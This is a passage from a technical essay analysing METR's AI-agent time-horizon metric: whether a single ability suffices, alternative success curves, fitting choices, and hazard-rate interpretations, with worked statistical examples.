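| 4 hours | 15% | 41% |

D does better on two-hour tasks than on half-hour ones. Its success rate drops below 50% at 23 minutes, jumps back above 50% just after one hour, and drops below it again at 2 hours 38 minutes. D therefore has no unique 50% horizon, but the fit would still return a single value because METR's curve can only fall as tasks get longer.

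METR's suite does change character with length, and the RE-Bench problems at its long end are largely about optimization.

### Testing for a second ability

One test is a factor analysis of the residuals. The analyst fits a model with one ability per agent, subtracts the predicted success rates from the actual ones, and correlates these residuals across agents for each pair of tasks. If one ability is enough, the residuals are only noise. With agents like C and D in the data, the residuals on debugging tasks would rise and fall together, and those on optimization tasks would move the opposite way. Factor analysis identifies such groups. To judge whether a group is real, analysts often use parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965. This method keeps a factor only if that factor explains more variance than the corresponding factor usually does in random data with the same number of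 agents and tasks.

Differential item functioning is a test of whether one group of agents passes a particular task more often than another group with the same estimated ability. Here the groups could be agents from two companies. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, cautions that the test doesn't identify the cause of such a difference. One company's agents might have a skill that the others lack, or the company might have trained them on the task.

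A simpler approach is to fit each kind of task separately, which gives every agent several horizons. If there is only one ability, all the fits should rank the agents in the same order, apart from noise, though an agent's horizons may differ from one kind of task to another. If every agent's optimization horizon were a tenth of its debugging horizon, for example, that would only mean that optimization tasks are harder for agents than debugging tasks that take humans the same time.

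All three tests work best with many agents, and METR has few. The 228 tasks of TH1.1 form 25,878 pairs, but Nguyen and Fithian's data contain only 26 AI systems. A correlation based on 26 systems has a standard error of about 0.2, so more than a thousand pairs would show correlations beyond ±0.39 by chance. Many tasks also contribute nothing, because nearly all agents pass them or nearly all fail. Separate fits also have too few tasks, because METR's families contain fewer than three on average, so an analyst would have to combine the families into a few broad kinds.

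Other agent benchmarks also test few agents on many tasks, partly because runs are expensive. According to *Agent psychometrics* (2026), evaluating one agent on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average. *CWE-bench* (2026) fits a Rasch model to 11 agents that each attempted 250 security tasks four times. The fitted abilities rank the agents in the same order as their success rates, which always happens in a Rasch model when all agents attempt the same tasks equally often. A plausible ranking from such a fit is therefore not evidence that one ability number is enough.

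### The evidence in METR's suite

Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between agents' success rates across tasks. Much of this correlation comes from the wide range of task lengths, which weakens it as evidence for a single ability. Nearly all agents pass the three-second questions, and most fail the eight-hour problems. Even C and D, with their opposite strengths, would have a correlation of about 0.62 on a suite with equal numbers of both kinds of task, spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours.

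The correlation of 0.38 between excess success rates is more informative, because it leaves out what human time and the agent's horizon already predict. If the fitted curve matched the average success of C and D at each length, their correlation would be −1, because each does better than predicted exactly where the other does worse. The positive average suggests that the agents share some residual difficulty. A model with one ability per agent can account for this if it also gives each task its own difficulty. Even with a positive average, there could still be groups of agents that resemble each other more than they resemble the rest.

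The success rates on METR's two harder suites give a better reason for doubt:

| Agent | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 46% | 11% |
| o1 | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 27% |
| o3 | 65% | 40% |

The first three agents rank in the opposite order on RE-Bench and HCAST. This could be chance, because RE-Bench had only seven tasks and about 56 runs per agent, which makes the difference between 4% and 11% about four runs. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini are harder to attribute to chance. The gap between them in log-odds is about 0.1 on HCAST and 2.2 on RE-Bench, whereas a Rasch model predicts the same gap on every task. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty can change the gap, but hardly by that much.

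Claude Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern. Its horizon falls by 40% without the public tasks, mainly because of its high RE-Bench scores. The public tasks are RE-Bench, one of the 66 SWAA questions and 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. Barry notes that Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on optimization problems elsewhere, and concludes that the drop probably just shows how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

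That conclusion is compatible with a second ability. If Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimization, as D is, its horizon depends on how many of the long tasks are about optimization. METR's intervals partly allow for this, because they account for chance in which tasks were selected, but they can't show which kind of work the horizon describes.

The messiness ratings are evidence against a second ability. Agents do worse on messy tasks than human time predicts, but if all agents share this penalty, greater task difficulty is enough to explain it. If handling mess were a separate ability, some agents would cope with it better than others of similar overall strength. Kwa and colleagues found similar progress on messier and tidier tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

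This is a rough test, because equal gains in percentage points need not mean equal gains in ability. A rise from 10% to 50% is larger in log-odds than one from 30% to 70%. The suite's tasks are also not very messy. Their average messiness score is 3.2 out of 16 and none scores above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 by the paper's estimate.

### Horizons in other domains

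METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) applied the logistic curve to nine existing benchmarks, mostly using published scores. Where a benchmark had only an overall score available, METR assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.6 per doubling of human time, and solved for the horizon.

METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if more than half of the AI systems had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28, which METR considered too weak a relationship for a meaningful horizon. Video understanding failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. This estimate uses the video's running time as the measure of length,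 but a person who can skip through a video may answer much faster.

Horizons for science questions, competition mathematics and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a desktop program, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR said it still wanted task-level results for the two computer-use benchmarks, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The gap may be even larger for physical work. In a January 2026 note, METR put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

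The exclusion rule makes the domains look more alike than they are, because it removes those where human time is a poor measure of difficulty. Such domains may be common outside software. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (April 2026), Mertens and colleagues used thousands of worker evaluations to study AI on labour-market tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite it as finding that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of these tasks. They add that a single difficulty number per task can be useful even where human time doesn't predict that number.

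A gap between time horizons in different domains is not in itself evidence of a second ability. Suppose every agent's computer-use horizon is one fiftieth of its software horizon. The two log horizons then have a correlation of 1 across agents, and one number per agent predicts both. An ordinary Rasch model would account for the gap by giving computer-use tasks higher difficulties. METR's fit can't, because it sets difficulty by human completion time. It therefore assumes that an hour of human work is equally hard for agents in every domain, which is false in this example.

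METR's finding that time horizons on computer use tasks are growing at a similar rate, about two years behind, fits this picture of a constant gap. The self-driving result, in which the time horizon of Tesla's system doubled only about 0.6 times a year, doesn't bear on whether one ability number is enough, because it comes from a different AI system. Only results from the same systems in both domains can show whether one ability covers them.

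### How strong is the general factor?

The best-known attempt to use one number across domains is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which put 179 AI systems and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They treat each benchmark as a single question in a two-parameter model, so the expected score of system $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

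where $C_m$ is the system's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. Computer-use benchmarks can simply have higher difficulties. But the formula assumes a single capability, so the index can't establish that there is only one.

Factor analyses test the assumption more directly, and most find one dominant factor. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed the scores of 96 AI system configurations on 12 benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor that accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 systems on 10 benchmarks. The two results are not fully independent, because both use scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

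*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that the factor may be so strong because all language models first learn to predict internet text. The factor can be weaker on broader tests. In *CogBattery* (2026), which gives cognitive tests to 54 systems, the first component explains only 39% of the variance, and parallel analysis keeps two components. The second barely meets the criterion, and it is no longer kept when the analysis uses only the 12 main measures.

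Zhu also tested whether several factors predict a system's score on a left-out benchmark better than one does. Three factors did better than one with the linear methods that predicted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees. With the linear methods, using three factors instead of one reduced the average squared error on the four benchmarks closest to paid work by 0.037, on scores scaled to a variance of 1. These data seem to reflect more than one ability, but the others improve the predictions only a little.

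The general factor is also strong partly because systems have improved over time. Newer systems do better than older ones on nearly every benchmark, which makes the benchmarks correlate. In Zhu's data, release date explains half the variation in the first factor, and removing the effect of date lowers that factor's share of the common variance by 15 percentage points. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared systems within shorter periods. The first component's share fell from 92% for systems released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 on. The later group has just four systems, so the drop is only suggestive.

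A small calculation shows why the range of systems matters so much. Let an agent's log horizon in each of two domains be the sum of a general part and a part specific to that domain. Suppose the general part has a standard deviation of 2.5 across agents, which is plausible for systems from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, and each specific part has a standard deviation of 0.7, or a factor of two. The correlation between the two domains is then

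$$\frac{2.5^2}{2.5^2+0.7^2}\approx 0.93$$

The general part varies much less among leading agents from the same year. If its standard deviation is also 0.7, the correlation is only 0.5, even though no agent's skills have changed. One number can therefore describe progress over several years well but still predict poorly which of this year's agents is better at a given kind of work.

### A scale that tilts as it rises

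Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, accepts that AI systems have a common axis of ability, much as people do. Lewis attributes this axis to the similarity between language models, and says it would fit poorly if people took AI benchmarks or AI systems took IQ tests. But Lewis objects that the mix of skills changes along the axis. Easy benchmarks test mostly knowledge, while the harder ones that appeared from 2024 on focus more on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. A system that is strong in those areas will then seem to jump ahead, partly because the harder benchmarks favour its strengths.

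The same thing happens to D when the longer tasks are mostly optimization. Lewis suggests this may explain why both the Epoch index and METR's horizons seemed to speed up in 2024, around when reasoning systems arrived. If both scales began measuring a different mix of abilities at that point, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

As evidence, Lewis found that the fitted slopes of benchmarks from 2024 on are about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, and about twice as steep without Epoch AI's regularization. Lewis rightly calls this far from conclusive. The two-parameter model lets each question have its own slope, so steeper slopes are compatible with a single ability. The newer benchmarks may just separate systems more sharply, in which case the index handles them correctly.

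METR's fit is more vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't give each task its own slope. Lewis describes SWAA and HCAST as two benchmarks joined end to end, and argues that HCAST should separate agents more sharply because its tasks chain many small steps together. If so, the fitted curve is a compromise between two slopes even if agents differ in only one ability. The stronger claim, that the two benchmarks require different kinds of ability, would need evidence that agents rank differently on SWAA-like and HCAST-like tasks. SWAA itself can't provide this evidence for recent agents, because they pass nearly all of its tasks.

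### Models with several abilities

Multidimensional item response theory gives each agent more than one ability. With two, the model is

$$P_{ij}=\sigma\big(a_{i1}\theta_{j1}+a_{i2}\theta_{j2}-d_i\big)$$

where $a_{i1}$ and $a_{i2}$ measure how much task $i$ depends on each ability, and $d_i$ sets how hard it is overall. A pure debugging task has one of the two weights at zero. If both are positive, strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other.

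*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits a multidimensional model in two stages, using 134 AI systems and eight benchmarks. It first estimates each system's ability on each benchmark, then runs a factor analysis on those estimates. This is equivalent to a model in which each question depends on only one of eight correlated abilities. Errors in the first-stage estimates pull the correlations towards zero, which can make the abilities look more separate than they are. Fitting a multidimensional model directly led to the same conclusions.

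The two-stage route would suit METR's data if a few broad kinds of task replaced the eight benchmarks. Each agent would get a horizon for each kind, still in minutes or hours. But METR has far fewer than 134 agents, and too few long tasks to divide among the kinds.

Another option is to fix each task's demands in advance, as METR does with human time. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) rates each task from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of each of several capabilities. Its model compares capability with demand through the logarithm of their ratio, just as METR compares the horizon with the human time. The model needs results from several agents, because one agent's results can't show whether the agent is strong in some capability or whether that capability counts for more. METR could therefore no longer fit each agent separately.

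Nguyen and Fithian include the number of abilities in their checklist for judging whether horizons are valid, but they assume without testing that one is enough. Nobody appears to have published a multidimensional fit to METR's runs. The simplest version would add one ability for optimization, which would require more optimization tasks at lengths other than eight hours. Most of the current ones are eight-hour tasks from RE-Bench, so it is hard to separate ability at optimization from ability at long tasks.

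## The shape of the success curve

Even if one ability were enough and every human time were exact, METR's fit would still assume that each agent's probability of success falls steadily along a logistic curve, from 1 on the shortest tasks to 0 on the longest.

The idea of a horizon needs only the steady fall. Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve $p_j(t)$ as agent $j$'s average success rate on tasks with human time $t$, and the horizon at success rate $q$ as

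$$h_{j,q} = p_j^{-1}(q)$$

which is the human time at which the curve equals $q$. If the curve always falls, there is at most one such time. The other two assumptions let METR find it with only two parameters per agent.

### Guessing on short tasks

A curve that falls to zero does not account for lucky guesses, which are possible in three of the five SWAA task families because their questions are multiple choice. The other two families are code completion and arithmetic.

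Guessing makes a weak agent's horizon too long. Suppose all the tasks were multiple-choice questions with four options, and an agent passed half of those that take people two seconds. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it knows only a third of the answers, because 1/3 plus a quarter of the remaining 2/3 is 1/2. With a slope of 0.86, it would know half the answers only on questions that take people about 0.9 seconds.

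Guessing affects only the oldest points on the plot, those for GPT-2 and GPT-3, which succeeded in 40% and 65% of their SWAA runs. Kwa and colleagues report success rates of at least 95% for every later agent they ran on the suite. METR didn't measure GPT-2 or GPT-3 again for TH1.1. Correcting for guessing would require a floor on the success probability for each multiple-choice task. A floor for each agent would also apply to eight-hour programming tasks, which nobody can complete by guessing.

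### Failures on easy tasks

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success for tasks far below the horizon. The odds of failure are $(t/h)^\beta$, so an agent with a nine-hour horizon and a slope of 1 should fail about one five-minute task in 100 and one 30-second task in 1,000. In METR's March note, Barry observes that agents fail easy tasks more often than the curve predicts, and that a few such failures can distort the whole fit.

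The reason lies in the log-likelihood. Barry's example is a group of tasks on which the curve predicts 99.9% success and the agent achieves 90%. Each of these tasks contributes

$$0.9\log 0.999 + 0.1\log 0.001 \approx -0.001 - 0.691 = -0.692$$

to the log-likelihood, before weighting. A prediction of 90% would have given −0.325, so the wrong prediction costs 0.367 per task, nearly all of it from the failures. In the middle of the curve, an error of the same size is cheap. Predicting 60% when the agent achieves 50% costs only 0.020, about an eighteenth as much.

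The fit can reduce this loss by lowering the slope, which raises the predicted failure rate on short tasks. With a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 12-hour horizon should fail about one in 20 five-minute tasks. But the same slope applies to the whole curve, so the curve also gets flatter for long tasks. As with METR's old regularization penalty, this lengthens a strong agent's 50% horizon and shortens its 80% horizon. Many failures on 100-hour tasks would limit the flattening, because a flatter curve would predict too many successes there, but TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours.

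Barry showed the size of the effect by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that every run on a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The altered agent did at least as well as the real one on every task, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. These horizons imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 1. No other agent's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6's was the closest to the end of the task range.

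A measure of ability shouldn't go down when an agent does better. With a fixed slope, the horizon can't go down in that case, because it depends only on the agent's average success rate and rises with it. This is another argument for a shared slope, because one agent's failures on easy tasks can hardly change it.

Most of the failures that matter here are probably on HCAST tasks of one to 15 minutes. Barry also dropped SWAA, which contains all the tasks of a few seconds, and the horizons changed by less than 10%. Some failures on short HCAST tasks may be due to broken tasks, since these failures look the same as those of an unreliable agent.

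In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, one reader fitted an S-shaped curve with a free top and bottom to the average success rates of all agents. The top was slightly above 1 with SWAA included, but only 0.7 without it. Agents as weak as GPT-3, which failed every HCAST task, pull down the average on even the shortest tasks, so the 0.7 doesn't mean that agents fail 30% of easy tasks.

### Other curves

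Barry's March comparison included several curves that treat easy tasks differently. The table below gives their formulas, where $x = \beta_j(\log h_j - \log t_i)$ is positive for tasks shorter than the horizon. The last two columns give the predicted success rates of an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two hours.

| Curve | Probability of success | 30-second task | 32-hour task |
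|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\sigma(x)$ | 99.9% | 20% |
| Reliability ceiling | $0.995\,\sigma(x)$ | 99.4% | 20% |
| Cauchy | $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(x)$ | 95.4% | 20% |
| Weibull | $\exp(-\log 2 \cdot e^{-x})$ | 99.7% | 12% |

The reliability ceiling allows for one failure in 200 even on the easiest task. Barry took the figure from research on how often people fail at trivial tasks, which suggests a rate between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, but did not choose the exact value carefully. In the example above, a prediction of 99.5% gives a loss of 0.21 per task instead of 0.367, so the ceiling reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

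The Cauchy curve approaches 1 and 0 very slowly, so an occasional failure on an easy task is unsurprising under it. It may overestimate how often such failures happen. It predicts that the agent in the table fails about 5% of 30-second tasks, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of only about an hour, passed nearly all the SWAA questions.

The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis. Unlike the other curves in the table, it is lopsided, and success drops faster beyond the horizon than it can under the logistic curve.

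Another option is to keep the curve and change how the fit measures errors. Least squares chooses the horizon and slope that minimize

$$\sum_i w_i\,(S_{ij} - P_{ij})^2$$

Predicting 99.9% when the agent achieves 90% is then penalized about as much as predicting 60% when it achieves 50%. Barry tried this penalty with both the logistic and the Cauchy curve.

The remaining methods don't assume a formula for the curve:

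- Local regression (LOESS) estimates the success rate at one human time by fitting a straight line to the nearest half of the data, and repeats this for every other human time. A task at distance $d$ gets the weight $(1-(d/D)^3)^3$, where $D$ is the distance to the farthest task included. The resulting curve can rise as well as fall.
- The monotone spline is a smooth curve that can bend at 15 points but never rises. Barry fitted it by least squares, separately for each agent.
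- Isotonic regression finds the never-rising sequence of success rates with the smallest squared error. Where longer tasks have a higher success rate than shorter ones, it averages neighbouring tasks until the rise disappears.
- A rolling average takes the mean success rate of all tasks within a factor of two of a given human time. It can also rise.

### How much the choice matters

According to Barry, the reasonable methods' estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Most of these methods lower recent agents' 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and raise their 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Most other agents' horizons change less.

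For some of the methods, Barry gives Opus 4.6's horizons after correcting for noise in the human times, along with the size of the correction. Undoing the correction gives these approximate values:

| Curve for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Reliability ceiling | 11 h 15 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |

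The ceiling has surprisingly little effect, given how much the failures on short tasks matter. This is probably because Opus 4.6 fails short HCAST tasks much more often than once in 200 runs, so a ceiling that allows for one failure in 200 doesn't help much. Sharing the slope has a far larger effect than replacing the logistic with the Weibull.

All four 50% horizons lie well inside the 95% interval that Cotra gives for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite, and Barry considers this the larger source of uncertainty. But the alternative curves mostly move the 50% horizon in the same direction, so adding more tasks of the same lengths wouldn't average out the error from a wrong shape.

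Held-out prediction doesn't settle which curve is right. The shared-slope logistic predicted best, followed by a group with similar errors: local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions, including the one with a ceiling. Barry doesn't list the Cauchy curve or the least-squares fits in this group. Local regression can follow almost any shape in the data, so it is mildly reassuring that it did no better than the logistic curve. However, it is also noisier, which may have cancelled out some of its advantage.

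An overall score also doesn't show at which success rates a curve is accurate. Nguyen and Fithian calculated their horizon score at every success rate from 0 to 1 and plotted the results in a Murphy diagram. Their two models did better than the shared-slope logistic at nearly every success rate above 40%. Both models keep the logistic link, so the improvement comes from how they treat difficulty and isn't evidence against the logistic function.

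### Sixty percent, then nothing

*How to game the METR plot*, published in December 2025, pointed out that the fitted curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet visibly misses the data. The model succeeded on about 60% (±15 points) of tasks that take one to two hours, but on none that take two to four hours. Its curve crosses 50% at 59 minutes, so it predicts less than 50% success on the one-to-two-hour tasks. The failures at two to four hours pulled the curve below the 95% intervals for both the half-hour to one-hour bin and the one-hour to two-hour bin.

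A drop from 60% to zero is steep, but it is consistent with success falling as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet also completed some tasks of more than four hours, so its success rate rose again after reaching zero, which violates that pattern. By one reader's estimate, Claude Opus 4.5 later showed a larger reversal, passing about a quarter of the tasks of two to four hours and about half of those of four to 16 hours.

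The post's author suspected that the tasks' topic was the cause. Only six tasks took two to four hours, and most came from cybersecurity contests. Anthropic may have avoided training its systems on such tasks, since attackers can use the same skills. If so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resembles the invented agent D, which does better on longer tasks when the mix of skills changes with length.

The agent's failure on all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range could also be chance. With a slope of 0.86, the fitted curve predicts a success rate of about 29% in the middle of that range. If the agent either always passes or always fails each task, and the tasks are independent, it would fail all six about 13% of the time. This result would be practically impossible if the roughly 48 runs on these tasks were independent, but repeated runs on one task mostly end the same way.

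The same reasoning weakens the claim about the intervals. Of the fourteen tasks that took one to four hours, eight are in the one-to-two-hour bin. With eight all-or-nothing tasks, the 95% margin around a 60% success rate is about 34 points. A 15-point margin seems to come from treating each run as separate evidence. The curve's prediction for this bin, about 42%, is well within the wider margin.

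A METR employee, speaking personally, replied to the post that many curves besides the logistic fit reasonably well. The employee had tried a curve that falls linearly with log human time, and the horizons still grew exponentially, although some of the fits were very bad. Another commenter had used local regression and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The post's author then leaned towards thinking the choice of curve didn't matter for the trend.

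A further comment explains why the choice of curve matters so little. Suppose the tasks are evenly spread on a log scale, from well below the agent's horizon to well above it. Any curve that is symmetric around the horizon then gives nearly the same horizon, because the agent's failures on shorter tasks balance its successes on longer ones. An agent that passes 75% of the tasks has a horizon at the 75th percentile of task length. On a scale from one second to 30 hours, that is about 1 hour 40 minutes, whether the curve is steep or shallow.

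These replies are convincing about the trend but less so about any single agent. The post's author had suggested defining the horizon as the start of the first bin in which success falls below 50%. That would apparently give Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of two hours instead of 59 minutes. This twofold difference is hard to see on a plot that runs from seconds to hours, but it matters to someone deciding which tasks to give the agent.

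### Two crossings, or none

If a success curve crosses 50% more than once, "the 50% horizon" could refer to any of several task lengths. Agent D's success rate, for example, falls below 50% at 23 minutes and again at 2 hours 38 minutes. The first crossing is the cautious choice, since D succeeds more than half the time at every shorter length. After the last crossing, D fails more often than it succeeds at every length.

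Methods that don't allow the success rate to rise with human time may also not give a unique 50% horizon. If D's results at 15 minutes, half an hour, two hours and four hours have equal weight, isotonic regression replaces the 44% at half an hour and the 56% at two hours with their average, 50%. Every human time from half an hour to two hours is then a 50% horizon.

The commenter who used local regression avoided having to choose. They kept every human time on a fine grid at which the estimated success rate did not differ significantly from 50%. These times form a set of plausible horizons, which can have gaps. The method gives no single best estimate, so the commenter plotted the median of each set.

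A curve might also never cross 50%. When Barry added noise to the human times and fitted Opus 4.6's results with local regression, some of the curves stayed on one side of 50%, so Barry could not give a corrected 50% horizon for that method. A logistic curve always crosses 50% unless its slope is zero. If an agent passes more than half of even the longest tasks, the logistic fit places the crossing at a longer time than any of the tasks.

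Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI able to do everything human experts can do, with a success rate of at least 80%, would have an infinite 80% horizon. Its success curve would level off above 80%, however long the tasks became. METR's fit assumes that success eventually falls to zero, so it could approximate such a curve only with a very shallow slope.

### Agents near the longest tasks

The balance between failures on shorter tasks and successes on longer ones requires tasks on both sides of the horizon. Near the end of the range, the fit has to estimate the horizon mainly from how success declines on shorter tasks, and the answer depends on the assumed curve. To see this, take one agent whose 50% point lies between two observed success rates, and another whose 50% point lies beyond them. The table gives the 50% horizon from each curve that passes exactly through the two observations:

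| Observed success rates | Logistic | Cauchy | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at 1 hour, 30% at 8 hours | 2 h 50 min | 2 h 50 min | 3 h 7 min |
| 90% at 2 hours, 70% at 16 hours | 59 h | 30 h | 50 h |

The curves agree to within about 10% for the first agent but differ by a factor of almost two for the second, even though both match the same data perfectly. More runs on the same tasks would make the observed success rates more precise but couldn't help determine which curve is right beyond 16 hours.

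Claude Opus 4.6 lies between these two cases. With its own slope, its curve predicts 37% success at 30 hours, so more than a third of the fall from 100% to zero would occur on tasks longer than any in the suite. With the shared slope, the curve predicts about 26%. METR would need roughly 70 tasks of about that length for this 11-point difference to be twice its standard error, assuming the agent either always passes or always fails each task. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

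This is why METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, although its longest tasks take people up to 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues explain that measuring a horizon accurately requires many tasks of about that length, which an agent completes at about the chosen success rate. Adding longer tasks helps. When METR moved from TH1.0 to TH1.1, which more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times.

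The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026 should move the edge further out. But Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates, so errors in the human times could replace some of the uncertainty about the curve. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty might not keep rising at the same rate on longer tasks. It could level off again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or rise faster, and a straight-line fit would not show the change.

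## Reading the curve as a failure rate over time

A success curve that falls with task length looks like a survival curve, which shows the share of patients still alive or machines still working after a given time. This resemblance suggests that agents may risk a fatal mistake at every stage of a task, which would give them more chances to fail on longer ones. If so, the curve describes what happens during a run as well as which tasks an agent can do.

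This account centers on the hazard, the rate at which runs fail among those that have not failed yet. The hazard is measured per unit of human time, so an agent is "one hour into a task" when it has done what would take a person an hour.

### A half-life for agents

The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this as an explanation of METR's data. With a constant hazard $\lambda$, the probability of success on a task with human time $t$ is

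$$P(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad h = \frac{\log 2}{\lambda}$$

Here $h$ is the half-life, as in radioactive decay, and equals the 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success.

Such a curve would arise if a task were a chain of steps and the agent had to get every one right. This would also explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both.

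The half-life fixes the horizon at every other success rate:

$$t_p = h\,\frac{\log p}{\log 0.5}$$

The 80% horizon is therefore 0.322 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord also drew exponential curves through the success rates of six agents. He judged that these fitted about as well as METR's curves while using one parameter instead of two, but he did not compare the fits formally.

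A constant hazard fit human performance less well. METR's baseliners succeeded at about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. A constant hazard would then imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded at more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve mixes people of different ability.

METR's curve can also arise without any hazard. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord, assumes that an agent's success depends on the hardest part of a task. Each task draws $n_T$ random numbers and each agent draws $n_M$ from the same distribution, and the agent succeeds if it has the largest number of all. Every draw is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability of success is

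$$\frac{n_M}{n_M+n_T}$$

If $n_T$ is proportional to human time, this is exactly METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes of 14 AI agents ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, fairly close to 1. In this account, long tasks are harder because they are more likely to contain something very hard, and it makes no difference when the agent reaches it. Ord replied that the constant hazard was a null hypothesis, and that he expected another account to improve on it.

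### Weibull fits and a change of mind

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, one of the alternatives that Barry later compared. It can be written as

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

The shape $\kappa$ determines how the hazard changes. At $\kappa = 1$ the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. Below 1 the hazard falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. For a 50% horizon of one hour, the predicted success rates are:

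| Shape $\kappa$ | 10-minute task | 1-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 79% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.37 | 70% | 50% | 22% |

Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading agents and about 0.37 for people. In February, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord was persuaded because $\kappa$ was significantly below 1 for every agent. The better fit alone was not enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Newer agents had lower hazards than older ones at all times, but similar values of $\kappa$.

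Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon, which is what a low, human-like $\kappa$ would produce. But its estimated $\kappa$ was similar to that of other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspected noise because there is little data on any one agent.

### Why a falling hazard can be an illusion

A curve fitted to many tasks can show a falling hazard even if no single task has one. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) explains that the highest-risk members of a group tend to drop out first, so the group's hazard can behave quite differently from that of its members. *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (Proschan, 2000, a reprint of a 1963 paper) examines air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jets. The pooled data suggested a falling failure rate, although each plane's rate was constant.

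The same can happen with tasks. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The hazard is constant within each group.

| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks | Apparent failures in the last half hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 min | 92% | 25% | 58% | 42% |
| 1 h | 84% | 6% | 45% | 23% |
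| 1 h 30 min | 77% | 2% | 39% | 13% |
| 2 h | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 10% |

The last column treats the averages as a single survival curve. It gives the share of runs that would fail in each half hour, out of those that had succeeded until then. This share is always 8% for easy tasks and 75% for hard ones, but the overall share falls from 42% to 10% because almost all the runs that survive the first hour are on easy tasks. This agent's 50% horizon is about 45 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 10 minutes. A Weibull curve through those two points has a $\kappa$ of 0.75, within Hamilton's range.

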